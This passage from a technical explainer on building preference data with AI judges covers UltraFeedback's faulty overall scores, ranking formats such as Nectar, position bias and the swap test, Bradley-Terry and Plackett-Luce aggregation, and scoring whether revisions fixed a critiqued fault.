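The team trained a critic model, UltraCM, on these critiques. One of its outputs shows that an overall score can fail to reflect the written critique. A model calculated that a hotel guest would save 530 pesos by paying for extra hours, when the correct answer was 250. UltraCM pointed out that a stay from 5 pm to 10 am lasts 17 hours, not 13, but still scored the answer 6 out of 10. A filter that kept everything scoring 6 or more would have kept this answer.

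GPT-4 gave UltraCM's critiques an average score of 5.92 out of 7, close to the 6.17 it gave GPT-3.5 Turbo's. These scores are weak evidence of the critiques' quality, because GPT-4 had written UltraCM's training data and, in the Shepherd study, gave inflated scores to critiques it rated one at a time.

### How well the aspect scores predicted human choices

The team tested the scores by training reward models on them and checking how often those models agreed with people about which of two responses was better. The training minimised

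loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

where m is the difference between the two responses' scores, rescaled to at most 1. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin. If GPT-4 had scored two responses far apart, the reward model also had to separate them by more.

One version used the average of the four aspect scores and another used the overall score, and both also trained on 409,677 pairs from other datasets. A third version used only UltraFeedback's aspect scores. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each version predicted correctly.

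| Scores used | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect average, plus other datasets | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Overall score, plus other datasets | 71.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| Aspect average only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |

Most of the 1.1-point difference between the first two averages comes from WebGPT, a set of answers to questions that need a web search. WebGPT is probably also the fairest test, because the extra training data came from the same sources as the other three benchmarks. Both versions could therefore learn the preferences in those benchmarks without UltraFeedback.

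Cui and colleagues suggest that the aspect scores did better because they were more precise, or because GPT-4 had seen the four responses together. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two kinds of score also differ in their scales and written levels. The error in the overall scores is another possible cause, which the paper doesn't discuss.

The team then used the best reward model, UltraRM, for best-of-n selection. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. UltraLM-13B won 76.5% of these comparisons with a single answer, 84.6% when UltraRM chose the better of two, and 91.5% when it chose the best of sixteen. This test is partly circular because GPT-4 both supplied UltraRM's training scores and judged the benchmark.

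The team trained another version of UltraLM by reinforcement learning with UltraRM's rewards. On a sample of AlpacaEval questions, human judges preferred its answers 78.5% of the time, though less often than GPT-4 did (83.9%). The team did not fine-tune a model on the responses UltraRM selected in either experiment.

### Agreement with people

Three students compared 400 pairs of responses, 100 from UltraFeedback and 300 from three chatbot test sets. For each pair they chose a winner or called a tie, so random guesses would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time.

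GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences better than individual ones. Part of the increase over its agreement with individual students is expected, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks. GPT-4 still disagreed with the majority in almost a third of its verdicts, and only a quarter of the pairs came from the dataset itself.

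People and GPT-4 can also give similar ratings on average but differ widely on individual datasets. On the 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, people and GPT-4 gave the team's models similar average win rates, 64.3% and 67.3%. But on Evol-Instruct, a set of complex instructions, people preferred the team's model 68.1% of the time and GPT-4 only 57.1%. On UltraChat, people preferred it 46.3% of the time and GPT-4 61.0%.

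GPT-4 and the students broadly agreed about writing and question answering, but not about reasoning (code, mathematics and logic), where GPT-4 called fewer ties and more losses for the team's model. To check these verdicts, an expert worked out the correct answer to each reasoning question and counted a pair as a tie if both responses were right or both were wrong. By this standard, the team's model won 42.1% of the comparisons, tied 26.3% and lost 31.6%, which closely matched the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had probably been choosing winners between answers that were both right or both wrong, and in a preference dataset such choices become training labels.

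### When the worst responses scored 10

Hugging Face's H4 team used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open chatbot that did unusually well for its size. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes taking the response with the "highest mean score" as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. This should make the task harder and the data more varied than always rejecting the worst response.

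In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the chosen responses in the pairs by score and saw that some at the top were poor. Its staff then compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques and found scathing comments on responses that had scored 10. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, the H4 team had used the overall score from the critiques rather than the average of the aspect scores.

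*Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a bug report by one of Argilla's developers, describes responses whose scores should have been 1 or less but had ended up as high ones, such as 10, 8 or 7.5. GPT-4's critiques of these responses were correctly negative, but the scores had changed somewhere between GPT-4's judgment and the published data. The report doesn't identify the step that caused this.

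Another developer looked for the affected rows by running the critiques through a sentiment classifier, a small model that labels text as positive or negative. About 1,800 prompts had a top score of 10 and a clearly negative critique. In most of the data, higher scores went with more positive critiques, but among the 9,964 entries with the highest scores, the correlation between score and sentiment was −0.604. The classifier also made mistakes. It labeled one critique positive with 99% confidence, although the critique said that the model had provided no output and had failed to follow the instruction. The count is therefore approximate, and Argilla later put it at about 2,000.

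That is about 3% of the prompts, and in each the faulty response would have become the chosen response. DPO then trained the model to prefer a useless response to a better one. The error affected Zephyr directly. Argilla mentions that Tülu, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, had also trained on UltraFeedback, but does not say which scores it used.

Argilla reported the error to both teams and made new pairs from the average of the four aspect scores, leaving out ties. The chosen response changed for about 30,000 of the 63,000 prompts. The error affected only about 2,000, so most of the changes occurred because two reasonable-looking scores from the same judge often rank different responses first.

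Argilla's staff also noticed that responses with high overall scores tended to come from weaker models. Counting how often each model wins is an easy check for this kind of fault. If Pythia-12B regularly beats GPT-4, the scores are probably wrong.

In December 2023 Argilla released Notus, a model trained with Zephyr's recipe on the new pairs. According to Argilla's model page, *notus-7b-v1*, the H4 team ran its own experiment to check the new method. Notus won 91.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, another chat test, against Zephyr's 7.34. The AlpacaEval improvement is smaller than the uncertainty of 1.03 points that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's score. The published results are therefore little evidence that replacing half of the chosen responses made a much better chatbot. One possible reason is that both candidates were good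 in many of those cases.

### The TruthfulQA questions

The Zephyr and Notus teams also both trained on UltraFeedback, which contains all of TruthfulQA, and then tested their models on TruthfulQA. Cui and colleagues had searched for overlap with only three test sets, removed 48 examples, and advised users to check the dataset against any others they planned to use. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out the overlap, and Argilla added a warning that the TruthfulQA results for both models were probably unreliable.

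It is unclear how much the overlap raised the results. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, training on only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts lowered a model's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 55.7. Training on all of UltraFeedback raised it to 69.3, and training on only the FLAN prompts raised it to 62.4. This suggests most of the improvement came from other data, although 811 examples may be too few to have much effect on their own.

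Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists three versions of the dataset from Argilla: one with averaged aspect scores, one that also leaves out the TruthfulQA prompts, and one that pairs the chosen response with every rejected response instead of a random one. A developer should check which version a download contains and how its chosen responses were selected.

### Turning several scores into one label

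Suppose a user asks for three ways to stop a cut apple from turning brown, in under 30 words. The scores below are invented, but they follow UltraFeedback's scales.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: names three methods without explaining them | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.50 | 7 |
| Long: explains five methods in 150 words | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 8 |
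| Mistaken: three methods, one of which doesn't work | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 | 5 |
| Blank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1, stored as 10 |

The short response ranks first by average score. The long one ranks first by the correct overall scores, because the judge gave more weight to its explanations than to its violation of the word limit. With the error, the blank response ranks first.

Only the last of these choices is clearly wrong. Whether the short response should beat the long one depends on how much the developer cares about following instructions, and a plain average gives that a quarter of the weight, the same as every other aspect. Truthfulness and honesty scores usually rise and fall together, so in practice accuracy may count for about half. The long response loses by only 0.25 even though it ignores an explicit limit.

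A developer can instead set a minimum score for each aspect. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) uses UltraFeedback's scores this way. In one test, a response counts as correct if it scores at least 4 for both helpfulness and instruction-following. None of the four apple responses would pass. In another, it needs a 5 for both honesty and truthfulness, and the short and long responses would both pass. Minimum scores prevent a strength in one area from making up for a serious fault in another, but they also reject more data. LLM-jp uses an extreme version of this approach, requiring top marks on all five of its criteria.

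Averaging is still common, for example in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). Zephyr's pairs are also still common, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses them for training. Data that contains only the labels "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't show whether a response won because it was more accurate or more detailed.

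### Helpfulness and safety

The missing information matters most when two aims conflict. For example, a detailed reply to a dangerous request may be more helpful but less safe than a refusal. In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three other scorers to test which aim the dataset's labels favour. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A scorer trained to assess safety agreed on only 45.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

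The safety scorer matched the label for 226 pairs, 24 fewer than expected by chance. A difference at least that large would occur about 3% of the time if the labels were unrelated to safety. The paper interprets the result as a sign that the labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than general quality.

The evidence fits that interpretation, but the effect is small. Many random pairs probably raise no safety question, so a safety scorer's preference between them means little. A test using only prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict would be more informative.

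Reducing the scores to one label is only part of the cause, because none of UltraFeedback's four aspects is safety. A developer who kept all four scores would still have no safety score. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations and warned that models trained on the data could behave harmfully. Tunstall and colleagues did not consider safety when they trained Zephyr. A developer who cares about safety needs to add it to the rubric before scoring begins and decide how to handle conflicts with helpfulness.

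### Later datasets and rubrics

Newer datasets have since outperformed UltraFeedback. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five public preference datasets. UltraFeedback raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average benchmark score from 50.1 to 51.4, while the dataset for Tülu 3, a later Allen Institute model, raised it to 54.0. The difference was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 58.4 with UltraFeedback and 59.6 with the Tülu 3 dataset. The datasets also differ in size and prompts, so better scoring of responses may not explain these differences.

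In both datasets, a separate reward model agreed with the chosen-or-rejected label for only 70% to 80% of the pairs. In the other pairs, the label may be wrong or the two responses may be almost equally good. Djuhera and colleagues therefore also had a judge model rate how clear and complete each prompt was. They combined these ratings with the reward model's output because neither was a good enough filter alone. Their selection from all five datasets was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and gave better results on key benchmarks.

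Other researchers have changed the scoring prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses an algorithm to choose which responses to score. Its truthfulness prompt keeps the five written levels and lists three kinds of error to look for: conflicts with known facts, conflicts with the instruction, and self-contradiction. Each prompt contains only one response, so the judge can't make the comparison between responses that Cui and colleagues recommended, but a response's score no longer depends on the other responses.

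Cost is another reason to change the procedure. To save requests, a tutorial by Argilla replaces the four aspect prompts with a single overall rating. This may be good enough for a trial run, but it removes the separate scores that made it possible to replace UltraFeedback's faulty scores. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses Cui and colleagues' original critique prompt, with its scale from 1 to 10, to evaluate trained models.

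A ten-point scale can be specific if the rubric describes what the scores mean. *SkillEvo* (2026) describes every two-point band of the scale it uses to choose customer-support conversations as test cases. A conversation gets 9 or 10 if the human agent gave a complete solution and several relevant facts, and 3 or 4 if the agent only passed the problem on or asked for more details. The rubric also separates how good a conversation is as a test case from whether its lessons apply elsewhere, so that the judge doesn't confuse the two.

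*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes a rubric in which reviewers compare scores with their written justifications, a check that would have caught UltraFeedback's error. Reviewers look especially carefully at every 0, because a 0 on any main criterion rejects the whole response. If the score is 0 but the justification mentions "multiple factual errors", which the rubric defines as a 1, the reviewer changes the score to 1. The rubric is for testing research agents, but a developer could have a second model make the same comparison on training data.

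Other work gives feedback on parts of a response. In *Text2Grad* (2025), a judge writes critiques of UltraFeedback responses and marks their good and bad passages. The evaluation penalises marked passages that are longer than necessary.

*FeedEval* (2026) compares two judges by how well models learn from the data they select. The researchers trained models to grade essays, using written feedback as part of the training data. Either GPT-5.1 or FeedEval, a judge built to assess how useful feedback is for teaching, divided the feedback into high and low quality. With FeedEval's selection, models trained on the high-quality feedback did better on every essay trait than models trained on the low-quality feedback. The average advantage for Qwen3-8B was 1.58%, compared with 0.43% for GPT-5.1's selection, which helped with some traits and hurt others. Using low-quality feedback as the baseline makes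 a filter look more useful than using a random sample would. Even so, GPT-5.1's scores barely separated the feedback that helped from the feedback that didn't.

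## Ranking several responses to the same prompt

Ranking is most useful when several responses have the same score, as two did in the ice example, or when a developer is building preference pairs for DPO. DPO uses only which response in each pair won, not how good either was, but filtering still requires scores.

### What each format costs

| Format | Calls for n responses | Calls for 7 | What the developer gets |
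|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | n | 7 | A level for each response, often with ties |
| Pairwise comparison | n(n−1)/2 | 21 | A winner for every pair, but no levels |
| Pairwise, both orders | n(n−1) | 42 | The same, plus a test of whether order matters |
| Listwise ranking | 1 | 1 | A complete order, but no levels |

Comparing seven responses in pairs takes 21 comparisons, and the judge reads each response six times, so it processes far more text than it would when ranking them in a single list. But pairwise comparison lets the developer check whether the judge is consistent. Only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible sets of verdicts fit an order from best to worst, so a judge that is guessing will almost certainly contradict itself. A listwise ranking can't reveal guessing this way because a single list can't contain contradictory verdicts.

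UltraFeedback's joint scoring of four responses falls between direct assessment and listwise ranking.

The order of a rubric's options can affect scores even when the judge scores one response at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a rubric with a fixed option order with scores balanced across different orders. Even for gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked response differed between the two in 21% to 38% of cases.

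### How GPT-4 ranked the responses in Nectar

In November 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released Nectar, a dataset of listwise rankings, and Starling-7B, a chatbot trained with it. Nectar has 183,000 chat prompts with seven responses each, which gives 3.8 million pairs, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The responses came from models including GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 ranked the seven responses to each prompt once.

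The ranking prompt closely resembles one that *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) prints in full for a smaller multilingual dataset modelled on Nectar. It labels the responses A to G and asks GPT-4 for fewer than 40 words on the merits and drawbacks of each. GPT-4 then writes the ranking as a string of letters, with ">" for better and "=" for a tie. The criteria are relevance, truthfulness, accuracy, sufficient detail, and creativity where the prompt calls for it. Devine added fluency in the language the user would expect.

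GPT-4 tended to favour the responses listed first and second. The Nectar team countered this with pairwise comparisons in random order. Devine adapted the idea by shuffling the responses and telling GPT-4 to comment on them in a separately shuffled order. The response that comes first may still have an advantage after shuffling, but no model always gets that place, so the error is spread randomly over all the models instead of consistently favouring one.

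The size of this effect varies a lot. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that, in 15,000 rankings of five responses, a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, where 20% would mean no effect. The researchers shuffled the responses anyway. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found a substantial skew towards later positions in lists of 25 recommendations. The correction method that most often put a suitable item in the top five also made the rankings depend most on the input order, which a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed.

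### Training a reward model on rankings

Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, describe how they trained a later and larger reward model on Nectar. They took a chat model and replaced its last layer with one that outputs the reward, r. Training then adjusted the model to make GPT-4's rankings as probable as possible. For a ranking of three responses with A first and C last, the probability is

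P(A, B, C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

and the loss is −log P. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best response remaining. The first fraction is the probability of choosing A from all three, and the second is the probability of choosing B from the two left. With seven responses, there are six such fractions. With two, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

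If the model gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the fractions are 0.67 and 0.73, so P is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If it gives them 0, 1 and 2, the wrong way round, P falls to 0.02 and the loss rises to 3.72.

The alternative is to split each ranking into its 21 pairs and use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, as OpenAI did to train the reward model for InstructGPT. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods approach the right answer as data accumulates, and that the full-ranking loss uses the data more efficiently. The proof assumes that the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. GPT-4's rankings violate the first assumption because they depend partly on each response's position in the prompt.

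### What Starling gained

The team then used reinforcement learning to train OpenChat 3.5, an open 7-billion-parameter chatbot, against a reward model trained on Nectar. The model card, Zhu, Frick and colleagues' *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, gives these results:

| Test | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, % of comparisons won) | 88.51 | 91.99 |
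| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge, % correct) | 64.3 | 63.9 |

The two chat scores rose, but GPT-4 judged both tests and had also ranked the training data. The knowledge score, which doesn't depend on a judge, fell slightly. The developers wrote that this kind of training mainly improves style, especially helpfulness and safety, and that their result shows what is possible when GPT-4's preferences are the target. They also warned that people might have other preferences, and that the reward model probably favored long responses and certain formats, as GPT-4 does.

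The rankings captured some of what people prefer. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the users' choice a higher reward 76.2% of the time, and the 34-billion-parameter one 80.7%. But Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that a reward model can be accurate on typical responses and still steer a chatbot wrong in training when the training data doesn't cover some kinds of response well. They recommend lowering the rewards for responses of those kinds.

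### Ranking the same responses five times

Devine tested how stable such rankings are by having GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the responses each time. Only 8.4% of the top responses came top in all five rankings, and 20.2% of the bottom ones came last in all five. GPT-4 was therefore more consistent in choosing the worst response than the best, which makes sense if several of the seven were good.

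Devine combined the five rankings using the Borda count. A response gets seven points for each first place, six for each second place and so on, and the totals determine the chosen and rejected responses. Devine also calculated Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). He trained models on the prompts with the highest values.

The model trained on the more consistent half averaged 7.91 on MT-Bench across six languages, compared with 7.71 for the model trained on the full dataset and 7.42 before training. A model trained on a random half scored lower than the one trained on the consistent half in every language, so the improvement didn't come just from using less data. These differences are small and GPT-4 was again the judge, as Devine acknowledges. Always choosing GPT-4's response and rejecting GPT-3.5's gave a lower average than the full dataset,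 which suggests that ranking the responses to each prompt separately helped.

### Position bias and the swap test

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, showed that changing the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions with ChatGPT as the judge.

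A judge that always chooses the first response will give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, so repeating the prompt won't reveal position bias. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore measured consistency across repeats and across response orders separately. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for repeatability but were the two most position-biased of the 21 judges.

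The swap test asks the judge about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose it gives these verdicts on ten pairs:

| Pairs | Original order | Reversed order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Prefers one response | Prefers the same response | Consistent |
| 7–9 | Prefers the first | Prefers the first | Flipped |
| 10 | Prefers the second | Prefers the second | Flipped |

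The flip rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The judge chose the response shown first in 12 of its 20 verdicts, once for each consistent pair and twice for each of pairs 7 to 9. *Reliability without Validity* measures position bias as how far this share is from one half, here 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. If the judge had chosen the response shown second both times for pair 9, the measure would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 40%. A developer should therefore look at the flip rate as well.

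There are three ways to treat the four flipped pairs:

- Keep them, using the verdict from the original order. If one response really is better, one of the two verdicts must be right and the other wrong, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. With the order chosen at random, about two of the four labels will be wrong.
- Drop them. If five of the six consistent verdicts are right, the remaining labels are 83% correct, compared with an expected 70% for all ten.
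- Mark them as ties, the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A tie is useful for building a ranking, where it can count as half a win for each side. Ordinary DPO needs a winner, so there a tie amounts to dropping the pair.

When there are plenty of preference pairs, the sensible default is to drop those where the judge's choice changes with the order of the responses. A developer with few pairs could send the inconsistent ones to a stronger judge instead. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and it can't catch a judge that prefers the wrong response both times.

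### How often judges change their verdicts

Flips are still common. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length. When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5-mini flipped on 27% of pairs when the article came before the summaries and 49% when it came after. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

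The summaries were very similar, so these comparisons were harder than most. But flips also occurred in pairs that weren't near-duplicates. Flipped pairs averaged 0.876 on a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, and consistent pairs averaged 0.868, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by removing the most similar pairs.

All four judges date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are not reliably better. On MT-Bench, position bias was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, both from 2026. A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) its verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of them and the first in both orders in only one.

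The measurement method can also exaggerate the problem. To save money, some developers read the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first word instead of letting it write its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which the judge did not begin with a verdict. They found that 89.7% of the verdicts flipped when read from the first word, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished writing. Developers should test a judge the same way they will use it.

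Letting the judge answer "equal" made verdicts less consistent on its own in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight settings. Judges often answered "equal" in one order and chose a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its disagreement between orders rose from 53% to 70% with the article first.

The option helped when the judge also wrote an analysis of both summaries under each criterion before comparing them. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. However, the judge picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called the summaries equal both times in more than half. Those ties may be accurate, but they leave few preference pairs. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not tell whether the remaining verdicts were more accurate.

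### Cycles and the Bradley–Terry model

A judge's pairwise verdicts can all pass the swap test and still not produce a consistent ranking. A judge might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it has more detail. In this cycle, no response beats both of the others. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) attributes cycles partly to position bias and partly to the judge's inconsistent reasoning.

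Cycles seem to be rare once the developer removes flipped pairs. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which all three pairs had a consistent winner, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected from a judge choosing at random. But the swap test leaves many pairs without a winner, so only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets qualified, depending on the judge and layout.

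The Bradley–Terry model, familiar from reward models, can also turn incomplete or contradictory verdicts into one order. Each response has a strength, s, in place of a reward:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

The developer then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose five judges compare three responses in both orders, which gives ten verdicts per pair:

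| Pair | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 7, B wins 3 |
| B against C | B wins 7, C wins 3 |
| C against A | C wins 6, A wins 4 |

The majorities form a cycle. Across all comparisons, A has 11 wins, B has 10 and C has 9. The best-fitting strengths are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C, so the order is A, B, C. The model gives A a 57% chance of beating C, although C won six of their ten comparisons.

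When every pair has the same number of verdicts, as here, counting wins gives the same order as Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry is more useful when some pairs have no verdicts, because it accounts for which opponents a response beat. If a response never loses, its best-fitting strength is infinite, so the developer has to add a small penalty for extreme values.

The strengths also show how much to trust the order. Here, they are so close that a training pair with A as chosen and C as rejected would be almost as likely to be wrong as right, so skipping the prompt would be safer.

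To rank whole models, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends comparing every pair and applying Bradley–Terry to the results. It also proposes a tournament that needs fewer comparisons.

### Giving better judges more weight

In the example above, all five judges counted equally. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability, γ, for each judge:

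P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ( γₖ · (s(A) − s(B)) )

A judge with a high reliability, γ, can distinguish candidates of similar strength, while one with γ near zero is close to guessing. The method estimates the candidates' strengths and the judges' reliabilities together from the verdicts, without needing correct answers. In one panel of eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a γ of 3.51 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had 0.046. If two candidates differ in strength by 0.5, Kimi would prefer the better one 85% of the time and the DeepSeek model 51%.

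On Chatbot Arena data, a ranking of 20 models from ten weighted judges had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes. The correlation was 0.970 when the judges had equal weights. Both correlations are very high, partly because each model appeared in many comparisons. A single response appears in only a few, so a developer selecting training data would need to estimate each judge's reliability across many prompts.

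Judges' agreement about models is also weak evidence that they agree on individual responses, and preference data depends on those individual verdicts. Zarei and colleagues' judges ranked the four summarising models similarly overall, but their agreement on individual pairs, corrected for chance, was only 0.29 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

*BayesJudge* uses swapped pairs to estimate each judge's position bias rather than its general reliability. On its scale, zero means no bias and negative values mean a preference for the second response. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored −0.11, GPT-4o-mini −0.57 and Claude Haiku 4.5 −2.35.

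Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures how well a judge's verdicts fit the ranking the method has learned, not whether those verdicts are correct. The method also assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If most judges on a panel are biased towards long answers, the method can learn a ranking that favours length and give a low weight to the one judge without that bias.

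## Checking whether an edit fixed the criticised fault

Ranking can only choose among the responses a developer already has. When the best of them still has a fault, the developer can ask for revisions, but then has to find out whether any of them fixed it. A common procedure has four steps:

1. A model responds to the prompt.
2. A person or a critic model writes a critique of the response.
3. A model writes several revisions, using the prompt, the response and the critique.
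4. A judge model answers a yes-or-no question about each revision, such as whether it deals with the critique. The developer keeps the revision with the strongest "yes".

The kept revision can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning, or as the chosen response in a preference pair with the original as the rejected one. If the revision still has the fault, fine-tuning on it teaches the model to repeat the fault. In a preference pair, both responses then have the fault, so DPO trains the model on whatever else the edit changed.

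### Scoring a "yes"

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this procedure imitation learning from language feedback. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, and paid annotators described the most important shortcoming of each one. The same model then wrote five revisions of each summary and scored them:

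score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P(Yes) is the probability the model gives to answering "Yes". The division leaves out the probability of any other answer. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, the score is 0.75. A plain yes or no would leave many revisions tied, while the score can separate two that both get a "yes". Models are sensitive to the exact wording of a question, so the team wrote five versions, averaged the five scores and kept the revision with the highest average.

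The paper says in one passage that the model judges whether the new text incorporates the feedback, and in another that it judges whether the revision is better than the original. These are different questions, and the results depend on which one a test measures.

### Why the longest revision won

In the first test, people ranked the revisions of 200 summaries by quality. The table shows how often each method's pick beat a randomly chosen revision, with ties counting as half a win.

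| Method of choosing | Beat a random revision |
|---|---|
| Longest revision | 65.0% |
| Reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons (OPT) | 63.3% |
| Reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons (GPT-3) | 61.8% |
| Yes-or-no score, best single wording | 58.0% |
| Yes-or-no score, average of five wordings | 56.0% |
| Yes-or-no score, worst single wording | 50.0% |
| Similarity between revision and feedback | 48.3% |

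The standard errors are about three points, so 56.0% is only two standard errors above chance. One of the five wordings did no better than chance, which is a good reason to average several.

Length worked well because of what the annotators complained about. In 77% of cases the feedback concerned coverage, meaning that the summary left out something important, and a revision that adds the missing information usually gets longer. The rule would probably fail on a dataset where most critiques asked for cuts. (Judges that favour long responses regardless of the critique are a separate problem.)

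The reward models estimated only whether a summary was excellent, without access to the feedback, yet they beat the yes-or-no score. The test measured overall quality rather than whether the edit had fixed the fault, which makes this result less surprising.

Scheurer and colleagues measured that separately by having people check whether each summary dealt with the most important point in the feedback.

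| Summary | Fixed the main fault | Beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without the feedback | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Revised with the feedback, chosen at random | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Revised with the feedback, chosen by score | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Written from scratch by a person | 74.0% | – |

Choosing by score raised the share of fixed faults by 7.8 points. A perfect check would pick a fixed summary whenever at least one of the five revisions had fixed the fault, which would happen 97% of the time if the revisions succeeded independently (1 − 0.504⁵). The real limit is lower, since when one revision fails to fix a fault, the others will often fail too, but the score probably missed many good revisions.

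More than four in ten of the selected summaries still had the main fault, so a developer who wants to keep only corrected responses also needs to set a minimum score.

In the first row, revisions written without the feedback beat the original 59.4% of the time, yet fewer than a third fixed the main fault. A general improvement is therefore weak evidence that the fault was fixed or that the critique was useful. A fixed fault doesn't show that the critique was useful either, since some of these revisions fixed it without the critique.

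The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 selected revisions. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries and 28.9% for one trained on human summaries. The revisions were therefore useful training data despite their remaining faults. No model was trained on randomly chosen revisions for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much selecting revisions by score helped.

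These models are now several generations old. In a preliminary test, they had to remove up to three named insults from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest succeeded less than 40% of the time, and none of the smaller ones reached 10%. Current models revise far better, but a single yes-or-no question can still combine several judgements.

### Four questions in one

The critique of response C in the ice example called for simpler words and an explanation that ice takes up more room than the water it came from. Suppose a model writes this revision:

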